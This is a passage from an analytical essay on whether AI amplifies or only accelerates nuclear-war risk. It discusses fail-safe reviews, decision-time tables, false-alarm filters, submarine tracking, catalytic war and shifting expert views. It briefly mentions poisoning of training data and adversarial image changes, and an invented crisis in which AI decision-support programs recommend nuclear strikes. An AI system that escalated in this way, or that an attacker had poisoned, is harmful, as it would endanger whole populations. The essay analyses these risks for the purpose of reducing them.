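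NTI chose these scenarios because their consequences would be severe, so they give little indication of which attacks are most likely. The 2018 report identified no publicly reported cyberattack on a nuclear weapon system, but it concluded that technical defences alone could not give enough confidence in these systems. The recommendations in NTI's summary include options for giving leaders more time to decide and norms to restrict the use of cyberweapons against nuclear systems.

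### Which condition to reduce first

If the risk is a simple product of its terms, cutting any one term to a tenth cuts the risk to a tenth. The best term to reduce is therefore the one a government can reduce most cheaply and with the most confidence.

Fixing individual flaws is an unreliable safeguard because nobody knows how many are left. After the 1980 alarm, several laboratories examined the chip and ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The most useful repairs did not depend on understanding the chip, and they would have worked against many other faults. NORAD gave its line checks a format that could not be mistaken for a warning, added error-checking codes, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's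 data with the sensors' own data before alerting the crews in most circumstances. Previously, any indication of an attack had been enough to alert them.

Cutting connections is less straightforward. In 1980, a false warning travelled over one link, and officers used other links to disprove it. Any separation of networks should therefore keep the links that carry the original sensor readings.

The main argument for de-alerting is that more time helps against a false warning whatever its cause. This is also a strong reason to address readiness first, especially plans to launch on warning. Both measures in Barrett and colleagues' table work this way. When both countries keep their submarines at a distance, the median risk falls by two-thirds, or by nine-tenths if leaders would launch only in a crisis.

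These results include the benefits but not the new risks. A country that believed the other's submarines were far away would be more exposed to a surprise attack from close by. Under the part-time alert proposed by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, each side would take its forces off alert at times the other could not detect, so that neither could pick a safe moment to attack. Better analysis of satellite images and communications, with or without AI, could make those times harder to hide. A government that gave up launch on warning instead would avoid both problems.

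### Examining the whole system

Governments can consider the three conditions together in a fail-safe review. This is a periodic, independent examination of nuclear weapons and the systems around them, intended to make accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in September 2026 that AI undermines several assumptions behind such reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgment is central to decisions. It wants reviewers to cover AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as in nuclear command.

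Few countries have carried out such a review. *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, a 2025 paper by Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues for the European Leadership Network (ELN), noted that the United States had completed one under President Biden but that Britain, China, France and Russia had yet to do so. A review is most useful if the reviewers can trace a fault from one organisation to another. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater found that four major commands of the US Air Force shared the management of missile warning. They wanted one commander to manage the equipment, but they wanted the people who judged whether an attack was real to stay separate from those who would respond to it. Reviewers of AI in nuclear command could look for the same separation by checking whether one program both assesses an attack and recommends the response.

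The ELN is also developing a Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework, which governments could use to examine six technologies in combination: AI, autonomous systems and drones, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technologies. The framework focuses on those likely to mature within five to ten years and on how they could jointly affect nuclear command and a leader's decisions. A government that assessed each technology separately could miss, for instance, that a deepfake might matter more just after a cyberattack had blinded a warning satellite.

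Pogrebna and colleagues doubt that conventional probability estimates can deal with such combinations, because there have been few nuclear crises and leaders under pressure misread each other in ways that statistics do not capture. They propose "digital twins", computer models of a decision-making system that take in new data continuously and let users change one element at a time. Between October 2024 and February 2025, they tested an early prototype with experts on nuclear decisions and new technology. They also warn that a government could use the tool to plan a nuclear war.

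A digital twin would be good at showing what happens when known parts fail together, and officials could use it to rerun the alarms of 1983 or 1995 with less time or worse intelligence. It would be much worse at finding the unexpected interactions that worried Perrow, because its builders can include only the interactions they know about. A model of NORAD in 1980 would have predicted the June alarm only if its builders had included the test messages used to check the communication lines.

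## Whether AI amplifies these dangers or only accelerates them

Analysts often agree that AI can find flaws, sort sensor data and plan attacks faster than people can. They disagree about whether this speed makes nuclear war more likely or only hastens mistakes and crises that would have happened anyway. The answer varies with how AI is used, and depends largely on whether people still have time to catch mistakes.

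### Four effects and a test for each

The effect of a particular use of AI is the difference between a world that has it and a world with the same governments, weapons and disputes but only the rule-based software that warning systems have run for decades.

| Effect | What AI changes | What would differ without it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | The same events come sooner or follow each other faster | The same events would happen in the same order and end the same way, but later |
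| Amplification | A given fault, attack or crisis is more likely to end in nuclear use, or does more harm if it does | Out of 1,000 similar events, fewer would end in nuclear use, or the resulting wars would be smaller |
| New path | Nuclear use can come about through a step that only AI makes possible | The sequence would break at that step, because no person or older machine could supply it |
| Reduction | A given fault, attack or crisis is less likely to end in nuclear use, or does less harm | Out of 1,000 similar events, more would end in nuclear use, or the resulting wars would be larger |

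Nobody can observe the same world with and without AI, so applying the tests means tracing a sequence of events step by step and asking who or what would otherwise have done the AI's part. The tests also apply to only one event at a time, but AI can change the number of events too. If a program halved the number of false alarms but made each remaining one twice as likely to fool a president, it would amplify the danger of each alarm without changing the yearly risk.

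In 2025 SIPRI similarly asked whether military AI creates risks that did not exist before, makes old ones worse or changes the basic way in which a conflict turns nuclear. The first corresponds to opening a new path and the second to amplification. The third is hard to test for because SIPRI does not say what such a change would look like. The question also leaves out the possibilities that AI reduces a risk or only accelerates it. SIPRI does not choose an answer, but most of its examples are of existing dangers getting worse. For instance, it points out that militaries have long faced automation bias, and that machine learning makes a program's output harder to challenge because operators cannot follow its reasoning.

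In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) sorted individual uses of AI into those that could raise nuclear risk, those that could lower it and those that could do either. They avoided labelling AI as a whole because they had learned from largely abandoned attempts to class weapons as offensive or defensive. Barbed wire, for example, protects a trench but also helps an attacker hold captured ground. Missile defence was one of the uncertain cases, because leaders who trust their defences may fear retaliation less.

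### The argument that AI only speeds things up

Several writers supply premises for the view that acceleration is all there is. Put together, they give this argument:

1. The weaknesses of nuclear forces are older than AI.
2. AI helps people exploit those weaknesses faster but does not add to them.
3. Defenders have the same tools and speed up as much as attackers do.
4. Attacks and crises will therefore come sooner and move faster, but will end in nuclear use no more often than before.

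Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017. They wrote that the challenge to strategic stability was "not unique" to AI, and participants in one workshop suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter. Stefanovich similarly holds that almost any action prompts a counteraction. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, thinks AI alone is unlikely to be a "strategic game changer". But none of them concludes that AI only accelerates existing dangers. Geist and Lohn call the challenge "more acute" with AI because the technology is advancing quickly and affects so many parts of nuclear strategy, and Johnson expects AI to reinforce the destabilising effects of other advanced weapons.

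The weaknesses are mostly old. NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened without AI. Even some dangers that look new have older counterparts. McDonnell and colleagues imagine an AI that passes launch authority to the most senior survivor still in contact with the forces. If it malfunctioned while another program was sending out orders automatically, the result could be an unauthorised launch. But the Soviet Perimeter system, which was also built to pass on launch authority, did not need machine learning.

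Machine learning has some weaknesses that programs with hand-written rules don't. An attacker can poison its training data, for instance. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also describe changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but make a model misclassify it. These methods are new, but they cause the same kind of error that armies have long tried to cause by fooling sensors with decoys.

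The claim that AI merely speeds up the use of old weaknesses is harder to defend, because some tasks are useless if they take too long. In October 1962, at least 36 hours passed between a U-2 spy plane photographing Soviet forces in Cuba and analysts alerting senior American officials. Faster analysis would have given President Kennedy's advisers an extra day to think about the same missile sites. But a mobile launcher would have been far away after 36 hours, so the photograph would have been useless for targeting it. Cutting the delay to a few minutes would make the photograph useful for that purpose.

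The US military wanted to use AI to target mobile missiles long before it was practical. In the late 1980s, a research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use expert systems, the rule-based AI of the time, to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bomber crews to carry out nuclear strikes on Soviet mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn write that twentieth-century AI performed poorly at such tasks and that newer methods could succeed. If they did, AI would amplify the danger by making a previously impossible attack possible, even though the goal and the weakness would both be old.

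### Flaws that would otherwise go unfound

The search for software flaws, where AI already helps both attackers and defenders, is the easiest place to examine whether defenders keep up. To use a flaw, an attacker has to find it before the owner fixes it or scraps the equipment. In an invented example, attackers without AI would take 60 years on average to find a particular flaw, and the owner would remove it after 20 years on average. If each side has a constant chance of success each year, attackers find the flaw first in one case out of four.

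| Who searches three times as fast with AI | Attackers' average time | Owner's average time | Chance that attackers are first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 years | 20 years | 25% |
| Both | 20 years | 7 years | 25% |
| Attackers only | 20 years | 20 years | 50% |
| Owner only | 60 years | 7 years | 10% |

AI merely accelerates the danger if it speeds up attackers and the system's owner equally, because attackers then find the same share of flaws as before, only sooner. If it speeds up attackers more, they also find flaws that would otherwise have gone unnoticed until the system was retired, which amplifies the danger. If it speeds up the owner more, it reduces the danger.

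AI probably gives the owner of a nuclear system the advantage in some parts of it and attackers the advantage in others. The owner should have the advantage with secret warhead designs. Attackers may have it with commercial parts, because AI can speed up the owner's search for flaws much more than the long tests that each fix needs.

Equal speed does not make rivals safer when they are using AI to make decisions rather than to look for flaws. McDonnell and colleagues describe a scenario in which the United States, Russia and China each use AI to try to act faster than the others. Any advantage would be temporary, and the leaders of all three countries would have less time to decide.

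### When a safeguard needs time

People need time to catch errors, so in a faster crisis they may miss one they would have caught in a slower crisis. The table shows the chance that nobody has caught an error by the time a decision is due, calculated with Barrett and colleagues' formula for unresolved alarms.

| Average time to catch an error | Decision due in 5 minutes | Decision due in 10 minutes | Decision due in 2 hours |
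|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 14% | 2% | practically zero |
| 5 minutes | 37% | 14% | practically zero |
| 10 minutes | 61% | 37% | about 6 in a million |

If errors take an average of five minutes to catch, halving a ten-minute window raises the share that go uncaught from 14 to 37 per cent. Each minute lost multiplies that share by about 1.2. Halving a two-hour window raises it only to about six in a million. The same increase in speed therefore amplifies the danger for a state that may launch within minutes, but does little more than accelerate it for one that would take hours. SIPRI makes the same distinction, contrasting the Russian and American forces on high alert with states that store their warheads apart from their launchers.

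AI can also improve these odds. If it halves the time needed to catch an error, the share uncaught in a ten-minute window falls from 14 to 2 per cent. McDonnell and colleagues note that carrying out a launch order takes 5 to 15 minutes of a missile's half-hour flight. If automation saved five of those minutes and the president used them to wait, the window would grow from ten minutes to fifteen, and the uncaught share would fall to 5 per cent. But AI can also worsen the odds without shortening the window. An error in a fluent, plausible summary may take ten minutes to catch instead of five, which would raise the share uncaught in a ten-minute window from 14 to 37 per cent.

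The formula assumes that officers are equally likely to catch the error in any given minute, but some checks take a minimum amount of time. Tracking the Norwegian rocket in 1995, for example, took about eight minutes. Such a check would always fit in a ten-minute window but never in a five-minute one. AI could have analysed the track faster, but it would still have had to wait for the rocket to fly its course.

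Fear of speed can also reduce the time leaders have to decide. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that governments may worry about losing an AI-driven conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance. Hypersonic missiles could create similar pressure, but Horowitz thinks AI is special because it combines speed with overconfidence and the temptation to leave judgment to a program. People in a hurry also rely more on quick intuition. A leader could therefore have less time and be slower to notice an error. In the table, these two changes together raise the uncaught share from 14 to 61 per cent.

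Johnson illustrates the danger with an invented crisis that lasts 85 minutes. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. Disinformation, cyber intrusions and missile movements follow, which an American decision-support program classifies as a threat, and it recommends a show of force. China's program classifies the rise in American military communications as a sign of a coming strike and recommends attacking first. The American program then recommends a limited nuclear strike. People approve the decisions, but they have about five minutes for each of the last few. If they had had days, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962, each side could have asked the other what it was doing. The story is not evidence of how likely such a chain is, and Johnson ends it by asking whether AI caused the war. Under the test for amplification, it did if the same collision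 would have ended in talks without the two programs.

### Filtered warnings

Software that screens out false alarms can reduce the danger by making them rarer, but it can also amplify the danger by making the remaining ones more convincing. Suppose that warning officers face 20 serious false alarms a year and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of fooling everyone. The yearly risk is then one in 500. A filter that leaves only two alarms a year would cut the risk to one in 5,000 if officers checked these as carefully as before. But they might check less carefully, because an alarm that has passed a good filter looks more credible. If each remaining alarm became more than ten times as likely to fool them, the filter would increase the yearly risk.

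A tenfold change in human error is large but not absurd. In the 1999 flight simulation, students whose computer aid failed to report an event were about 13 times as likely to miss it as students without the aid. Those students missed real events, whereas the danger here is that officers accept false ones, so the figure does not apply directly. Practice also matters, because a crew that sees two false alarms a year has only two chances to practise rejecting one.

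Horowitz expects trust in a new system to change over time. Early on, people tend to believe it works better than it does, and they stop looking for its mistakes. Later the system may become better than its reputation, and they may ignore good advice. Ideally, trust eventually matches performance. If trust follows this pattern, a filter could amplify the danger in its first years and reduce it afterwards. Matching trust to performance is difficult in nuclear warning because crews can learn how often the filter passes a false alarm, but they have no real attacks from which to learn how often it would miss an attack.

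Horowitz also makes a more optimistic argument, that fully automating early warning would go against militaries' own interests because they test their systems strictly, want them to work, and serve leaders who dislike giving up control over escalation. This is a persuasive reason to think militaries won't remove officers altogether, but it is less reassuring about officers who stay at their posts and trust the machine too much, because a military can let that happen without deciding to.

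### Submarines and the fear of being tracked

Better tracking of missile submarines would amplify the danger if it led a state to doubt its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack and so to act early. This danger is not new, because navies have hunted these submarines for decades. AI could help track them by combining signals from sensors placed in narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that collected ocean data and sought to train programs to outperform people at tracking. Sensors must still be close to a quiet submarine to detect it, so actual tracking probably amplifies the danger only slightly for now.

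The amplification from fear could be larger. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable" to be destabilising, and that a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than one that already works. They do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that a nearly effective system would frighten the state being tracked into raising its readiness while leaving it with many weapons it could fire in error. The test therefore has to account for beliefs about AI as well as its actual capabilities, by asking whether the state would have raised its readiness if it had never heard of its rival's system.

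Russia's land-based missiles show how hard it is to tell whether AI amplifies nuclear dangers or only accelerates them. Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap the large silo-based ones it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Geist and Lohn think it changed course because it feared that the United States could track the mobile missiles. It then developed the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile that it would probably have to launch during an attack or lose. This moved Russia towards a more dangerous posture. However, American precision weapons and missile defences worried Moscow well before AI did, and the Sarmat also replaces an ageing Soviet missile, so Russia might well have built it even without AI.

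The experts at RAND's workshops disagreed about whether tracking would succeed. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could find an opponent's retaliatory forces. Another, which included a prominent AI researcher, replied that states could fool the learning programs and keep their launchers hidden. Participants in a later workshop preferred to attack the sensors and communication links that the AI depended on. That might work, but if any of those sensors also provided nuclear warning, the attack could be misinterpreted in the way Acton describes.

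SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to survive in the near term and small ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, to become more vulnerable. If so, AI gives states with small arsenals the strongest reason to raise readiness. These states have so far mostly kept their warheads in storage, and raising readiness would remove the protection that storage gives them against false alarms.

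### Catalytic war

A third party could also trick two nuclear-armed states into going to war. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) revives the Cold War term for this, "catalytic" war. Strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, though no such war ever happened. They chose the term because a catalyst starts a chemical reaction without being used up, and the plotter would hope to escape unharmed.

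Johnson's modern example is a 2016 report on a website called AWD News, which falsely claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. In an earlier case, after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai in November 2008, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert.

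These cases show that AI did not create the path to catalytic war, since people deceived nuclear-armed governments without it. But AI changes who can attempt such deception and how well. Johnson thinks a cyberattack on early-warning satellites or radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but that AI will lower this barrier. AI can also forge several kinds of evidence at once, so that a false report, a fake recording and a suspicious signal seem to confirm each other. More people could then make a convincing attempt in any given crisis, which amplifies the danger even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before.

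Having more time to decide helps against forgeries more than against most other dangers. If investigators need a day on average to expose a forgery, it will go unexposed through a ten-minute decision window 99 per cent of the time, but through a week's delay only about once in 1,100 cases. The short window would matter mainly if the forgery coincided with a false sensor alarm.

AI does not give anyone a new reason to start a catalytic war. Most governments would suffer badly from a nuclear war between great powers, and anyone caught provoking one could expect retaliation. But a third party that wanted only to spoil relations between two rivals might misjudge how they would react and cause such a war by accident.

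A war over AI itself is a better candidate for a new path. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) discusses an idea from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create an opportunity for a disarming preventive strike. That motive could not exist without AI. Lonergan treats the idea as an example of hype about military AI. Geist and Lohn also set superintelligence aside in 2018, arguing that it would make the world unrecognisable and either save or destroy humanity. Both judgments look less sound since July 2026, when leading technologists warned that they could be close to automating AI research. A government could strike without proof if it was afraid enough that a rival was about to succeed.

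### Who expects what, and who has changed their mind

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a February 2025 search that found several hundred works on the subject published since 2022, with a mainly negative tone. The search gives only a rough picture because it used a chatbot and left out work by or about the US military, which is generally more positive about AI. In a review two years earlier, however, McDonnell and colleagues found that early writers saw only danger, while later ones had begun to see benefits too.

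Geist and Lohn sorted their workshop participants into three groups. "Complacents" thought nuclear war was too complex, and the data too scarce, for AI to make much difference. "Alarmists" thought even barely working algorithms would frighten opponents and might fail in use. "Subversionists" stressed that an opponent could trick the AI, which might be destabilising or might reassure a state that it could still hide its weapons. Progress since 2018 has badly weakened the complacents' claim that the problems were too hard for AI, but their point about scarce data still stands.

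SIPRI has become more worried, though partly because its later work covers a different subject. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues found it too early to judge AI's net effect. They could hardly imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, and thought political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. They also saw a possible benefit if a weaker state used AI to make its retaliation more secure. SIPRI's 2025 paper concludes that decision-support systems and autonomous conventional weapons could both undermine stability. It has different authors and deals with AI outside nuclear forces, so it does not directly contradict the earlier view.

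Paul Scharre and Michael Depp have changed their emphasis but not their conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), they wrote that misused AI could have "world-ending effects" but that AI could also reduce risk through better warning and more resilient retaliatory forces. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they report that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon and that governments have made modest progress on human control. These findings are reassuring about AI inside nuclear command, but less so about the conventional military uses of AI that worry SIPRI. Scharre and Depp also note that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran.

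Stefanovich was once reassuring on one point but has since become conditionally pessimistic. In about 2019 he argued that all the parts of a warning system were very unlikely to be wrong together. By 2025 he wrote that new technologies could lead to "a nuclear apocalypse" or help avoid one, and that nobody could class them strictly as stabilising or destabilising. In PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter he wrote later that year, he calls the changes in warfare evolutionary but their cumulative results dramatic. He argues that AI makes retaliation and early warning more reliable but also improves missile defence and the targeting of an opponent's weapons. He expects the destabilising effects to outweigh the stabilising ones unless the major powers communicate properly. They have since let New START expire and promised a dialogue with no timetable, so his condition is largely unmet.

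Johnson and Daryl Kimball both worry about speed, but Johnson sees more potential benefits. He thinks AI could give commanders better information and more time, and could help nuclear forces survive an attack. Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association in September 2026, argues that AI will leave less time for human judgment and distort the choices that leaders see, and that self-improving systems will only increase the risk of catastrophe. He also fears that AI-guided attacks on nuclear infrastructure could provoke nuclear retaliation. He cites India's 2025 strikes on Pakistan, although Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

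AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes the most sceptical position, arguing that nuclear use will always come down to decisions of politics and war. That is a good answer to stories about a computer launching missiles by itself, but Yeltsin's decision in 1995 was also political, and he could make it well because his officers had time to track the rocket. Politics largely determines whether a crisis occurs, but AI can affect what leaders believe during it and how much time they have to discover their mistakes.

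People who expect AI to make nuclear forces safer disagree about which uses would help. Hruby and Miller judged in 2021 that AI for communications and decision support was relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, but that automated retaliation was highly risky. Their confidence in decision support now looks too high, since language models have given inconsistent advice in simulated crises. McDonnell and colleagues summarise other proposals. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams thought AI could prevent false alarms and help governments understand their opponents. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin wanted an American "dead hand", an AI-based command system that would make up for shorter warning times. Luke O'Brien replied that an enemy could destroy its sensors early in a war and leave the system with too little data.

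Jaganath Sankaran suggested an AI that would generate arguments that no attack was happening when everyone feared one. This is almost the reverse of Lowther and McGiffin's dead hand, because it would speed up the discovery of a mistake rather than the launch. Officers would stop paying attention to Sankaran's program unless it was right most of the time, and an opponent planning a real attack would have a strong reason to feed it reassuring data.
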